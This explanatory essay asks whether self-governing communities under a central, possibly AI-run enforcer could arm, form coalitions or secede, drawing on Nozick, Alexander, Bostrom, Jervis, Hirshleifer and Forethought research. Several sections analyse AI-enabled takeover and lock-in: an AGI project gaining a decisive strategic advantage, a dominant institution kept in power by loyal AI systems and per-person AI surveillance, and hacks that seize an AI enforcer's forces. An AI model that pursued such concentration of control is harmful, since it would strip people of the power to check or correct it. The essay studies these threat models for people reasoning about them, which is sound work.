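# Can self-governing communities arm, combine or secede under a central AI enforcer?

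## What is the arrangement, and how could its members undermine it?

A patchwork is a world of many self-governing communities under one central authority with a short list of powers. Communities can be any size, and each has its own laws and way of life, so a strict religious town and a city with hardly any rules might be a day's journey apart. The authority leaves them alone in nearly everything. Its main job is to keep them from using force on each other, and an authority with that job is called an enforcer. Philosophers have discussed such arrangements since at least the 1970s, and some writers on advanced AI picture the enforcer as a machine, or as an institution that machines run.

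An enforcer could break down or abuse the people it protects. It could also suffer erosion from below, losing control because the communities under it build up their own power, join forces or secede. Whether a patchwork of self-governing communities can survive this erosion depends on how much stronger than its members the enforcer must be, and on what it must forbid them to stay that strong.

### Nozick's framework for utopia

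The best-known version comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Most of the book defends the minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does little else. The last chapter reaches the same state by a different argument, which starts from how much people differ in temperament, ability and what they want out of life. Nozick lists many people, among them Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and Moses, and thinks no single kind of life could be best for all of them. He therefore offers utopians a framework of many different communities, which people can enter if the members will have them, leave if they wish, and shape to their own taste.

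The framework is libertarian, but the communities inside it need not be. One community may restrict which books circulate. Another may require everyone to share equally, with no opting out, because members agreed to this when they joined. Nozick even allows that every community might choose not to be libertarian.

Nozick introduces the enforcer when he moves from a thought experiment to the real world. In the thought experiment, a person can imagine a world and its inhabitants into existence, and each inhabitant is free to leave for a world of his or her own imagining. One world affects another only by drawing away some of its members. Real communities share a planet, so they "impinge upon one another", as Nozick puts it, and have problems of foreign relations and self-defence that the imaginary worlds don't.

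To deal with these, he introduces a central authority. Its main role would be to stop some communities from invading others and seizing their people or goods. It would also settle disputes that the communities could not settle peacefully, and uphold each person's right to leave. Exit, meaning a person's move from one community to another within the patchwork, raises problems. Someone may want to leave after the community has paid for her education on the understanding that she would use it there. Someone else may want to leave just after committing a crime. Children have to learn what other ways of life exist, though their parents may have founded the community to get away from those ways of life.

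Nozick says little about the authority itself. He asks how people would select it and how they could make sure that it did its job and nothing more. He then sets the problem of controls aside, saying he has nothing special to add to the standard literature on federations and checks and balances. He assumes that the authority is "powerful enough to perform its appropriate functions", but does not work out how much power it would need against communities that are free to grow.

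Nozick expects trouble from imperialistic utopians, who would force everyone into one pattern of community. They will oppose the framework for as long as anyone disagrees with them, and Nozick replies, more or less, that you can't please everybody. Missionary utopians hope that everyone will come to live in their pattern, but they will only use persuasion. They will support the framework, though with less enthusiasm than existential utopians, who just want their own kind of community to exist for those who like it and can support the framework wholeheartedly.

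The imperialist can act on principle, and Nozick constructs a consistent position for him in a footnote. Suppose a certain way of life is best for everyone, including corrupt people, but corrupt people would never choose it and our society has no way to become one of uncorrupt people. Then somebody will have to impose that way of life forever. A community that sincerely believed this would have a lasting reason to become stronger than the enforcer, however fairly it was treated.

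Nozick presents the framework as a way to discover which communities suit which people, by letting people try many and seeing which ones last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* raises the objection that, if the aim is to learn as much as possible, a contest with no rules would teach more, because it would also show which communities could defend themselves. It replies on Nozick's behalf that the framework does not simply rule out imperialists. It includes a further experiment, in which everyone else finds out "how, if at all," they can cooperate to protect themselves. This is a reasonable defence of the argument's logic, but it accepts that the experiment might fail.

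### Alexander's Archipelago

The blogger Scott Alexander described a similar scheme forty years later. His essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), on the site Slate Star Codex Abridged, starts from a complaint about liberalism, which lets people do as they like so long as they harm no one. If harm means only violence and theft, the government has no grounds to restrict a tobacco billboard, even though it leads to more people getting cancer. But if harm includes indirect damage to the moral fabric of society, every faction has a case for banning whatever it dislikes, and the old conflicts over how other people live start again.

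Alexander's solution is to let people sort themselves into communities. In his thought experiment, a wizard reveals an unknown archipelago and gives a free galleon to any group large enough to start a self-sustaining colony. Religious conservatives form one community, social justice activists form another, and people who want to lose weight form one without open boxes of donuts at work. The wizard then sets up a united government, UniGov, and gives it powers one at a time.

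He begins with a ban on war. Every community contributes to a common military, whose only job is to crush anyone who tries to invade a neighbour. UniGov also handles externalities, or harms that cross borders. If some communities' carbon emissions threaten to destroy others, UniGov makes them stop, using the military if necessary. It stops communities from broadcasting unwanted media at each other, so that each can decide how much contact it has with the rest. UniGov protects the right to leave most fiercely. Anyone who wants to leave can go to a UniGov embassy and receive free passage, and if a community coerces a person into staying, UniGov burns its city and salts its fields. Because children may not know that they can leave, UniGov enforces strict laws on child-rearing and sends its own representatives to teach every child about the other communities. It may also tax people who use one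 community's expensive schools and then move somewhere cheaper.

Alexander says that UniGov does very little apart from the measures on children and taxes, but those are large exceptions. Its responsibilities start with preventing invasion and extend to the school curriculum. Each addition may be sensible, but it also gives some community another reason to resent UniGov. A community of devout parents, for example, might fully accept the ban on war and still want UniGov's teachers gone.

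Loyalty holds the Archipelago together. In what Alexander openly calls his fantasy, the Christians, the capitalists and everyone else are intensely patriotic about UniGov because it lets them stay different. Atheists and Christians are enemies only in the way that two parties in one country are. Alexander does not ask what would happen if a community lost this loyalty and began to arm, looked for allies or declared independence. This omission matters more than it would in some other schemes because UniGov's military depends on the communities' own contributions. A community that held back its share would weaken the enforcer and could spend the savings on itself.

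In *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star*, posted on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous critic EverythingWrongWithSSC asked who would volunteer for this military and who would control it, and presumed that UniGov's legitimacy would come from controlling the soldiers. Other readers answered that the Archipelago is a model to think with and that nobody had proposed to build it. They have a point. Alexander himself doubts that it is practical, because the real world lacks a vast frontier of unsettled land. In the story, that frontier also lets a group that is unhappy with its neighbours sail away to an empty island without taking anything from anyone. Where people already own the land, a new community needs some of it, and needs more if it expands.

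### The singleton, and why the enforcer might be an AI

*What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers include preventing any external or internal threat to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Such an authority could do without loyalty, which is a fragile basis for a world order. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic could be a singleton, but a government of the whole Earth would not be one if independent space colonies were within reach.

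The singleton could leave people to run their own lives. It could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom suggests that if it were a superintelligent machine, its inhabitants might hardly notice it from day to day. It could act as "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", such as security, which is very nearly the role of the enforcer in a patchwork.

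Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that it could solve coordination problems, such as arms races and a race to colonise space, that many independent powers may be unable to solve. His main worry is that a singleton might turn out bad. If it did, there would be no other states to overtake it, intervene or take in its emigrants, as there may be when an ordinary state goes bad.

By definition, erosion from below cannot succeed against a singleton as long as it remains one. This does not help the patchwork much, because it leaves open what an enforcer would have to do to have that power over internal threats. Bostrom writes that a singleton might be stable forever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies allowed it to keep internal challenges from emerging. An enforcer with those tools could be very discreet, but it would be hard to say that it had only a few powers.

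The enforcer is imagined as an AI mostly because an AI could avoid some weaknesses of human governments. Rulers die, and rivals can exploit the succession, but an AI need not die. Soldiers and police can desert, take bribes or refuse to fire on people from their home town, but an AI that operates its own machines does not rely on them. Software can also be copied, so one enforcer could be present in every community at once and would survive the destruction of one of its buildings. These features make an AI look like a better guardian of a standing order than any king or committee, though how hard it would be to overthrow is a separate question. Replacing soldiers with machines also removes a protection, because soldiers can refuse a bad government's orders.

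Imagined AI enforcers vary considerably in how visible they are. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the physicist Max Tegmark's twelve scenarios for life after advanced AI. In one of these, "Benevolent Dictator", everybody knows that the AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is a good thing. Bostrom's subtle enforcer is at the least visible end of the range.

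Such an authority might also arise without anyone designing a utopia first. Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the first project to build artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. If AI progress then became fast enough, the project might pull so far ahead of everyone else that it became a de facto world government. It would hold a decisive strategic advantage, defined as technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. Such a project might raise an army very quickly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence, and seize the resources of space. The note presents this scenario as speculative. How likely it is depends on how fast AI progress is, how long it lasts and how far one project can manage without outside suppliers.

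A patchwork's enforcer needs a decisive advantage in a narrower sense than world domination, meaning that no member, and no coalition likely to form, could defeat it. An enforcer that could beat any ten communities might still lose to two hundred acting together, so its safety would depend on whether that many could ever agree to act. The advantage is also relative, so the enforcer can lose it without losing any weapons if its members grow stronger.

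### Arming, coalition and secession

A community can reduce the enforcer's lead by building up weapons, or things it could turn into weapons, until the enforcer can no longer defeat it or can do so only with terrible harm. A community can also gain power without weapons. Forethought gives the example of a coalition of countries that govern an AI project together and vote by population. With advanced technology, a country could multiply its citizens very fast, including digital ones, and take over the project by outvoting the rest. Forethought would therefore fix each country's voting power in advance, but it admits that the fixed shares could become badly out of proportion over time.

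Communities can also form a coalition. No member needs to be dangerous on its own, so an enforcer that inspected them one by one might find nothing wrong. The danger depends on whether the members can pool their strength and trust each other long enough to use it.

A whole community can also secede, withdrawing its land, people and machines from the enforcer's authority. Secession differs from exit, in which a person moves elsewhere but still lives under the same enforcer. Nozick and Alexander protect exit, not secession. Even the dissidents who sail off in one of UniGov's galleons remain inside the Archipelago. A community may secede with no hostile intention, but the effect on the enforcer can still be grave. On Bostrom's definition, an independent power within reach is enough to end a singleton, even if that power never attacks. Secession also makes the other routes easier, since a community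 outside the enforcer's authority can arm as it likes and offer itself as an ally to those still inside.

So the patchwork faces a dilemma. If the enforcer is weak, a community or alliance that outgrows it can overthrow it, and every other community then loses its protection too. To be strong enough to be safe, the enforcer has to keep its lead while its members invent things, multiply and get rich. Unless it can outgrow them indefinitely, it will have to cap their weapons, computing power, AI capability or reach into space. The caps would bind peaceful communities along with dangerous ones, because an existential utopian with a large scientific project and an imperialist planning conquest may want the same machines, and the enforcer may not be able to tell them apart until it is too late. Caps would therefore restrict the promised freedom of communities to become whatever their members want.

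## Why would a protected community build up its power?

A protected community may build up its power because it doesn't fully trust the enforcer, and some communities would want power for reasons unrelated to protection. Without these motives, communities would have little reason to arm, and caps would be unnecessary. The enforcer already protects them, and weapons are expensive, so a community that bought none could spend the money on whatever its members came together to do. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) agrees that no state would want an army if states had complete faith in collective security, meaning that all of them would defend any one of them.

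### Insurance against the enforcer

A community might keep weapons in case the enforcer breaks down or changes for the worse. Jervis points out that leaders who sincerely support the existing order cannot bind their successors to it, and neither can whoever runs an enforcer. Small risks also add up in an order that is supposed to last. If the enforcer has a one in a thousand chance of failing each year, it has about a 10% chance of failing within a century and a 63% chance within a thousand years.

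An AI enforcer might be more reassuring than a human one. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), describes how a dominant power could make a constitution last indefinitely. The power would build an AI with the goal of enforcing the constitution, give it authority over all military and police machines, and periodically reload the original AI to check whether later versions had drifted. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant. Such an enforcer should change much less than a parliament. But it would also preserve its makers' mistakes, and a community that could not inspect the system would have to trust that it worked as described.

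As insurance, a modest arsenal could hold off the neighbours if the enforcer simply stopped working, but it would achieve very little if the enforcer turned on the communities with its decisive advantage intact. Arming for insurance therefore makes most sense as a precaution against collapse, and even then a community that could arm quickly afterwards would not need to arm now. Jervis makes much the same point about states that can survive a surprise attack, since they can mobilise when war is close or has already begun. A town of ten thousand people might not have that long. It could compromise by owning ordinary-looking factories that could switch to making weapons.

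### Fear of a neighbour

A community with no quarrel with the enforcer may still worry about the community next door. Jervis defines the security dilemma as a situation in which many of the ways a state makes itself safer make others less safe. Bars on the windows protect a household without threatening its neighbors. By contrast, Britain before the First World War needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade. When Germany built its own fleet, the British thought it could only be meant for use against them, though each side could explain its own ships as a precaution.

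In a patchwork, a neighbour's growth matters only to the extent that people doubt the enforcer. Where they do doubt it, the patchwork's design makes the security dilemma worse. Jervis expects the dilemma to be worse among small states than large ones, because small states are easier to destroy and have less room for error. He also expects it to be worse where values differ sharply, since being conquered by people much like oneself is less of a loss. A patchwork may well have both small states and sharp differences in values. An atheist commune defeated by an expanding theocracy next door, for example, would lose everything its members had moved there for.

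Their preparations would then worry the enforcer, because they shrink its lead whatever their purpose. It might respond with closer supervision, which the commune could take as a sign that the enforcer was changing for the worse and a reason to prepare further. In Jervis's account, such spirals happen because leaders who know that their own arms are defensive wrongly assume that everyone else knows it too, so they treat any objection as evidence of bad intentions. When the US Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson told it that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty. An enforcer that reasoned like Acheson would wrongly conclude that communities that feared it were planning aggression.

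### Offence, defence and Jervis's four worlds

According to Jervis, how dangerous this becomes depends on two variables. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy another's forces and take its territory or to protect one's own. This affects how much a community must spend to offset a rival's new arms, and so whether an arms race slows or escalates. Suppose each dollar a rival adds can be offset with 50 cents. If one community spends an extra $100 million, its neighbour answers with $50 million, the first responds with $25 million, and the race dies out after they have spent about $200 million between them. If offsetting each dollar takes $1.50, the replies run to $150 million, $225 million and $338 million, and keep growing. The balance also matters in a crisis, because even a community that wants peace has a reason to strike first when attacking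 works better than waiting.

The other variable is whether observers can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. A line of forts is clearly defensive, but most weapons are harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles seem purely defensive, yet Egypt needed them to cover the battlefield when it attacked Israel in 1973. Where the difference is clear, peaceful states can protect themselves without frightening others, and an aggressor reveals itself by acquiring offensive weapons. Jervis combines the two variables into four possible worlds.

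| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive preparations look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states behave like aggressors, and crises easily turn into wars. | The security dilemma remains, but peaceful states can usually all be fairly safe. Jervis thinks most of history was like this. |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression can succeed. Its victims get some warning. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons. |

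A patchwork with advanced AI would probably belong in the top row, because much of a community's power would lie in dual-use capabilities, which have peaceful uses but could also be used for force. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a present-day example. The two are the same AI model with different safeguards, and the version for general use has extra ones that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic can withhold those abilities from its customers, but a community that trained a similar model for medical research would have them whether it wanted them or not, and its neighbours would know this.

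It is harder to say whether the patchwork would favour attackers or defenders, because the answer varies with the kind of conflict. In cybersecurity, defenders may win in the end. According to *Excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, a reader's summary, Anthropic first gave an earlier Mythos model only to industry partners, to get through a risky period by letting them patch software before attackers had comparable tools. Near Earth, attackers may have the edge. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that better weapons, more mobile spacecraft and better tracking all favour the attacker, although deliberate investment in defence could offset this. Over interstellar distances, defenders may again have the advantage. MacAskill thinks holding a star system could take far fewer resources than capturing it, but he adds that past defensive advantages, such as those from castles and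 trenches, were temporary.

So a patchwork confined to Earth and nearby space could start out close to the doubly dangerous world, with only trust in the enforcer to keep its members calm. Mistaken beliefs about weapons could also put it there. Before 1914, European leaders thought that offence had a large advantage, so they hurried to mobilise first. The war soon showed that trenches and machine guns favoured defence. Jervis thinks that the same technology would have produced the doubly stable world if the leaders had understood it. Communities with AI weapons that nobody had used in a war could misjudge them at least as badly.

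### Expansionists who wait

None of this matters to a community that wants power to spread its way of life. Nozick's imperialist, who believes that one pattern is best for everyone, does not need to feel threatened to want power. Such a community might still join the patchwork. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, argues that expansionist cultures may accept it as a bargain with their rivals, because it spares them a war and gives them a region of their own, and "something is better than nothing". Ramsahoye adds that their agreement could be a deception to stay in contention. The article is mostly concerned with the spread of ideas, but the bargain has the same weakness where weapons are involved. A community that signs because it would lose a war has no reason to keep its word once it would win one, so it cannot credibly promise not to use the power it later gains.

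MacAskill observes that people with almost any values, not only fanatics, can serve those values better if they hold on to power, and that giving it up might even look reckless to them, since someone worse could take over. He also expects advanced technology to let people live indefinitely. Leaders who planned to be alive in a thousand years would find it easier to behave well for a century.

MacAskill supports this with history, including the Albigensian Crusade of 1209 to 1229, which killed about 200,000 people while destroying Catharism, a dissenting form of Christianity in southern France. Such cases show what believers have done when they had the upper hand, but they are weaker evidence that believers without it will wait quietly for generations. In a patchwork, discontented members can leave, and the founders' grandchildren may not care about the mission. However, MacAskill thinks people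 will eventually be able to choose the values of the next generation, which suggests how a community could prevent this.

The patchwork's treatment of expansionist communities could also make them more dangerous. Ramsahoye holds that if methods of spreading a culture advance faster than defences against them, containment will not be enough, and other cultures will have to exclude or even eliminate the expansionist ones. A community that expected to be excluded or eliminated would have a strong reason to arm early and in secret.

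However, an expansionist community gains from waiting only if it is growing faster than the enforcer. If it is growing more slowly, its position worsens every year, and its best chance may be now.

### Growth without hostile intent

The balance can move just as far without any plan behind it. Let the enforcer start with resources E and a community with a smaller amount M, and let them grow at constant rates g_E and g_M. If the community grows faster, it draws level after

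t = ln(E/M) / (g_M − g_E)

years. The rates here are continuous ones, so growth of 20% a year counts as ln 1.2, or about 0.182. A community with 1% of the enforcer's resources that grows by 20% a year, while the enforcer grows by 10%, draws level in about 53 years. If the community doubles every six months and the enforcer every year, it takes under seven.

These periods grow only with the logarithm of the enforcer's starting lead, so an enforcer with ten thousand times the community's resources, rather than a hundred times, would merely double them, to about 106 years and just over 13. But the community's growth has to continue for the whole time. In the 53-year case its economy becomes more than 15,000 times as large as when it started, and it could run out of land, energy or ideas long before that. Equal resources also don't guarantee equal force, because an enforcer that spends everything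 on security can stay ahead of a richer community that spends very little on it.

Still, a community might outgrow the enforcer for ordinary reasons. An enforcer with a short list of powers would probably collect a modest tax and spend it on policing, while the communities reinvested what they earned. Communities would also grow at different rates, since one might value leisure and another might fill its territory with robots. The threat to the enforcer comes from the fastest-growing community, even if average growth is low and the people in that community care only about medicine or astronomy.

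### Could one community outgrow all the others?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers the more extreme possibility that the country leading in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage by economic growth alone, growing until it produces more than 99% of the world's output. His conclusions are tentative, and he leaves aside whether other countries would use force to prevent this.

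When countries grow at the same exponential rate, their relative sizes never change. Davidson thinks that artificial general intelligence, once it can also do physical work through robots, would probably end this pattern. A country could turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output, so growth would keep accelerating. He notes that most economists do not expect a significant acceleration. In his simple model, an economy that starts at Y₀ reaches Y₀/(1 − kY₀t) at time t, where k is a constant, so its growth rate rises in proportion to its size. The formula eventually goes to infinity, so it can only describe a limited period. Within that period, an enforcer that started with a hundred times a community's output would grow tenfold while the community grew by less than 1%.

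Outgrowing the rest of the world would suit an enforcer that began as the largest economy. It would not help an enforcer funded by a small tax, because the biggest producers would gain the advantage. Davidson acknowledges that trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely grow together as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all other countries formed a trading bloc, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could get the United States there, and together with its allies it already produces more than half.

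No country makes everything it needs, and advanced computer chips depend on steps carried out in many places. Davidson argues that a leader could still withstand cutting itself off. Even if the break reduced every country's output by two-thirds, the leader would keep its share of world output, and an economy that doubled every year or faster would soon recover. The leader might also separate gradually, or threaten a break to get a trade deal that preserved its lead.

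Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously. Copying technology is easier than inventing it, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for long periods. American companies would earn a great deal by having their AI systems direct workers in German factories, for example, to build better robots. But those robots would then be in Germany, and so would the next generation they built. To prevent this, the leading country would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. Davidson concludes that it probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. He can imagine such an effort from a small group that had seized power in a coup, or from a bloc of allies determined to leave authoritarian rivals behind.

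Would-be allies might also hesitate because some of their partners could later turn on them. If 51 out of 100 equally rich people band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together despite this, and a single country can forbid its regions to split off. Both answers fit a patchwork fairly well, since many of its communities would have a common creed and their own government. Such a community might also find it easier than the United States does to refuse profitable sales, but it would struggle to get anywhere near half of world output.

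Davidson's calculation for a single company shows how fast it would have to grow to overtake the rest of the world. The company starts with $1 trillion of machines and buildings, and the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson originally expected capital to double about once a year just after artificial general intelligence, which would be far too slow for a company whose lead in AI might last only months. He later added that faster doubling was more plausible, because AI could by then be well beyond that level.

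Space could make a lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever collected the rest would have a far larger economy than any on Earth. If each country took a share in proportion to its size, the leader would stay ahead even after the others caught up in technology. Its lead would become overwhelming if the first to arrive could take nearly everything. The early steps might look entirely commercial. In a 2026 podcast, researchers at Forethought discussed why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the country could use this to shut out its rivals. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* suggests that a country might also build up its industry in space slowly and stealthily.

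In a LessWrong discussion of Davidson's argument, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter thought Davidson had overestimated how fast technology would spread, because once AI systems do all the research, no human knows the secrets and no human spy can get near them. The commenter concluded that even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the world if other nations neither attacked it nor imposed a very strong trade embargo. In a patchwork, the enforcer forbids the others to attack. The enforcer would therefore be protecting the community most likely to overtake it, and could stop that community's growth only by acting against people who had not attacked anyone.

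## How much stronger than its members must the enforcer be?

A community could defeat the enforcer while still much weaker, because smaller forces sometimes beat larger ones. An enforcer meant to last for centuries would give its members many chances to try. The lead it needs therefore depends on how reliably the stronger side wins and how often the enforcer is challenged.

### The odds in a single contest

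Economists who study conflict use a contest success function, a formula that turns the strengths of two sides into each side's chance of winning. In the most common version, a challenger of strength M beats an enforcer of strength E with probability

M^k / (M^k + E^k)

where k measures how far superior strength decides the outcome. If k is 0, strength makes no difference and the contest is a coin toss. If k is 1, the contest works like a raffle in which strength buys the tickets. At higher values the stronger side wins more and more reliably. Against an enforcer ten times as strong, a challenger has a 24% chance when k is ½, a 9% chance when k is 1 and a 1% chance when k is 2. When k is 4, the chance is one in ten thousand.

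Nobody knows what k would be in a war between a community and an AI enforcer, and it would probably differ between a cyberattack and a siege. The formula also doesn't define strength. Troops who refuse to fight and weapons already destroyed in a surprise attack add nothing to E.

The lead an enforcer needs also depends on what the challenger is trying to do. One community might want to overthrow the enforcer, while another only wants to be left alone. Where defence has a big advantage, a town that could never capture the enforcer's bases might still be able to keep the enforcer out. The enforcer's own survival would be very secure in such a world, but its job is to stop invasions, and for that it must sometimes be able to enter a community and disarm it. So it may need a bigger lead to do its job than to survive.

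### Why lasting is harder than winning

If the chance of overthrow is p each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one overthrow in T years is 1 − (1 − p)^T. At 0.1% a year, this is 63% over a thousand years, the same as for an enforcer with a 0.1% yearly chance of breaking down by itself. To keep the total to 1% over the same period, the enforcer would have to hold the yearly risk to about one in a hundred thousand.

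The table gives the lead this would take, on the assumption that the enforcer faces one serious challenge a year.

| Chance that one challenge succeeds | Chance of overthrow in 1,000 years | Lead needed if k = 1 | Lead needed if k = 2 | Lead needed if k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Nearly certain | 99 times | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| 0.1% | 63% | 999 times | 32 times | 5.6 times |
| 0.001% | 1% | 100,000 times | 316 times | 18 times |

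With k at 2, an enforcer ten times as strong as its challenger wins 99 wars out of 100, but it would almost certainly lose at least once if it fought a war every year for a thousand years. The table also shows that the lead an enforcer needs depends heavily on k. If strength is very decisive, an enforcer 18 times as strong as its strongest challenger is safe for a thousand years. If each side's chance of winning is only proportional to its strength, the enforcer would have to be 100,000 times as strong, a lead that hardly any state has ever had over a serious rival.

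One serious challenge a year is a lot. If there were one a century, an enforcer with a tenfold lead would have about a 10% chance of falling within a thousand years with k at 2, and a 61% chance with k at 1. How often communities attack will depend partly on the size of the lead. If a community weighs its prospects and would gain twenty times as much from victory as it would lose from defeat, it will attack whenever its chance of winning is better than 1 in 21, or about 5%. A tenfold lead deters this community if k is 2 but not if k is 1. Nozick's imperialist might accept far worse odds.

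The enforcer's other option is to keep reducing the risk of overthrow. If the risk starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century, the total chance of overthrow never exceeds about 18%. With k at 2 and a challenge every year, the enforcer must start out 32 times as strong as the strongest member and widen that lead by about 0.35% a year. After ten centuries the lead would be about a thousandfold and the yearly risk about one in a million. The enforcer could then stop widening the lead, because another ten thousand years at that level would add only about 1% to the total chance. The required growth is slow, but for a thousand years the enforcer would have to outpace whichever community is strongest at the time.

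The 63% figure depends on the assumption that the risk is known and independent from year to year. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that the enforcer has a flaw that gives it a 1% risk every year, and a 90% chance that it is practically invulnerable. The risk in the first year is still 0.1%, but the chance of overthrow within a thousand years is only about 10%. If such an enforcer falls at all, it will probably fall fairly early. The founders of a patchwork would therefore face less risk overall, though they would not know which kind of enforcer they had built.

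### Hirshleifer on armed anarchy

Perhaps the communities could hold each other in check without an enforcer. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), the economist Jack Hirshleifer worked out when this is possible. He defines anarchy as contestants seizing and defending resources such as land with no authority above them, and he thinks it can be quite orderly. In his model, each contestant divides what it has between production and fighting. The contest success function then determines how much land each one holds, and whoever gains land can support more fighting.

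Because success compounds in this way, small differences in effort can have large effects. If two rivals devote shares f₁ and f₂ of their resources to fighting, their holdings settle at the ratio (f₁/f₂)^(k/(1−k)), as long as k is below 1. When k is ½, a community that devotes twice as large a share to fighting as its rival ends up with twice as much land. When k is 0.9, it ends up with 512 times as much. Once k reaches 1, no division of the land is stable and one side takes everything. Hirshleifer illustrates the difference between low and high k with the two world wars. In the first, trenches and machine guns limited what superior force could achieve, while in the second, tanks and aircraft let the stronger side use its advantage.

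The contestants must also have enough left to live on after arming themselves. In the simplest version of the model, two equal rivals each spend a share k/(2 − k) of their resources on fighting, which is a third when k is ½ and 82% when k is 0.9. The share rises with the number of rivals and approaches k when there are very many. Thousands of communities without an enforcer would therefore spend about half their resources on arms even if k were only ½.

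This suggests that an enforcer is most necessary where its job is easiest. If k is well below 1, communities could live under armed anarchy, though they would have to devote a lot of their resources to arms, and an enforcer would need an enormous lead to be safe. If k is well above 1, anarchy would collapse into rule by one power anyway, and an enforcer that already had a moderate lead could keep it with little danger. But a high k also makes it more dangerous for an enforcer to fall behind. With k at 4, a challenger with twice its strength would win 94% of the time. Hirshleifer's contestants also fight over land continuously and can recover from a bad year, whereas an enforcer that loses once may be gone for good.

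### The dominant institution

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman think advanced AI could bring the risk of overthrow very close to zero. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), they consider a "dominant institution" that has uncontested military and economic dominance, can make any number of AI systems that reliably share its goals, and tries to stay in power. They argue that nobody on Earth could overthrow it for at least millions of years. Their claim is about feasibility, and they say little about whether anyone would want to build such an institution. Their argument doesn't require superintelligence, only AI that can do every task as well and as cheaply as a human.

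The argument starts with the loyalty of the dominant institution's AI systems. A human government needs its subjects, who can bring it down by refusing to work or fight. Loyal AI systems would do all of this for the dominant institution, from commanding its forces to producing the energy and materials they run on, so a general strike would fail. Opponents could hurt the institution only by attacking it, and it would have many more AI systems than they did.

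Attackers would also have trouble finding enough of the institution to destroy it. It would keep copies, all over the Earth and eventually on other planets, of whatever it needed to rebuild itself, so only a worldwide attack could destroy it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect its margin of military strength to be so large that even light surveillance would probably detect a community trying to become strong enough to hold it off. The institution would make mistakes, but it could change its procedures whenever it noticed one. This is one way the yearly risk could keep falling even if the institution's lead stopped growing.

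As an extreme measure, the institution could assign each person a loyal AI to watch them all the time. *AGI and Lock-in* treats this as affordable but probably excessive. It quotes a 2022 price of about $10 an hour for computing power comparable to a human brain's, or $87,600 per person per year. For eight billion people, that is some $700 trillion, about seven times world output in 2022. However, the price of computing has fallen by a factor of somewhere between 6 and 300 per decade. Ten years at the fast end of that range would cut the bill to about $2.3 trillion, while ten years at the slow end would leave it larger than 2022 world output. If AI makes computing cheaper and the world much richer, as *AGI and Lock-in* expects, the cost will become small.

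The argument assumes uncontested dominance at the outset, so it doesn't establish how much stronger the enforcer must be. Its claim is that an institution with a very large margin can keep it, but it doesn't specify how large the margin is. A patchwork's enforcer would lack the economic dominance the argument requires if it lived on a modest tax and bought its chips and electricity from its members, who could also refuse to sell. The argument also needs AI systems that stay loyal. The authors acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, though they think people could work it out given enough time and effort. They also point out that a loyal AI may not understand what a more capable one is doing, so the institution might have to stay at the forefront of AI or forbid any AI better than its own.

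Their main stated doubt about military threats is that some hacks might do worldwide damage where power is very centralised but much less where it is spread out. This is a serious worry for an enforcer whose whole army is software and machines, because a hacker can capture forces as well as disable them. A community with a tenth of the enforcer's strength would need to capture 45% of the enforcer's forces to match what remains. A community with a hundredth of its strength would need 49.5%. Multiplying the enforcer's lead by ten therefore adds almost no protection against an intruder who can take half of its forces at once.

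Redundant copies would not help much either if they all had the same flaw. An enforcer could instead run several differently built systems that check one another. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests taking a majority vote among AI systems with different backgrounds, though mainly to guard against errors of judgement rather than break-ins. Such precautions would make a single catastrophic hack less likely, but they are unrelated to the enforcer's strength.

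### The world police force of the 1960s

Governments once seriously discussed a similar enforcer, though with human soldiers. Early in 1960 the American Secretary of State, Christian Herter, suggested that complete disarmament would require a world authority whose own armed forces would grow until no state could challenge them. In his *Foreword* (1963) to a collection of papers on the subject, the political scientist Lincoln Bloomfield wrote that this was limited world government under another name. He suspected that its proponents had not fully understood what they were proposing.

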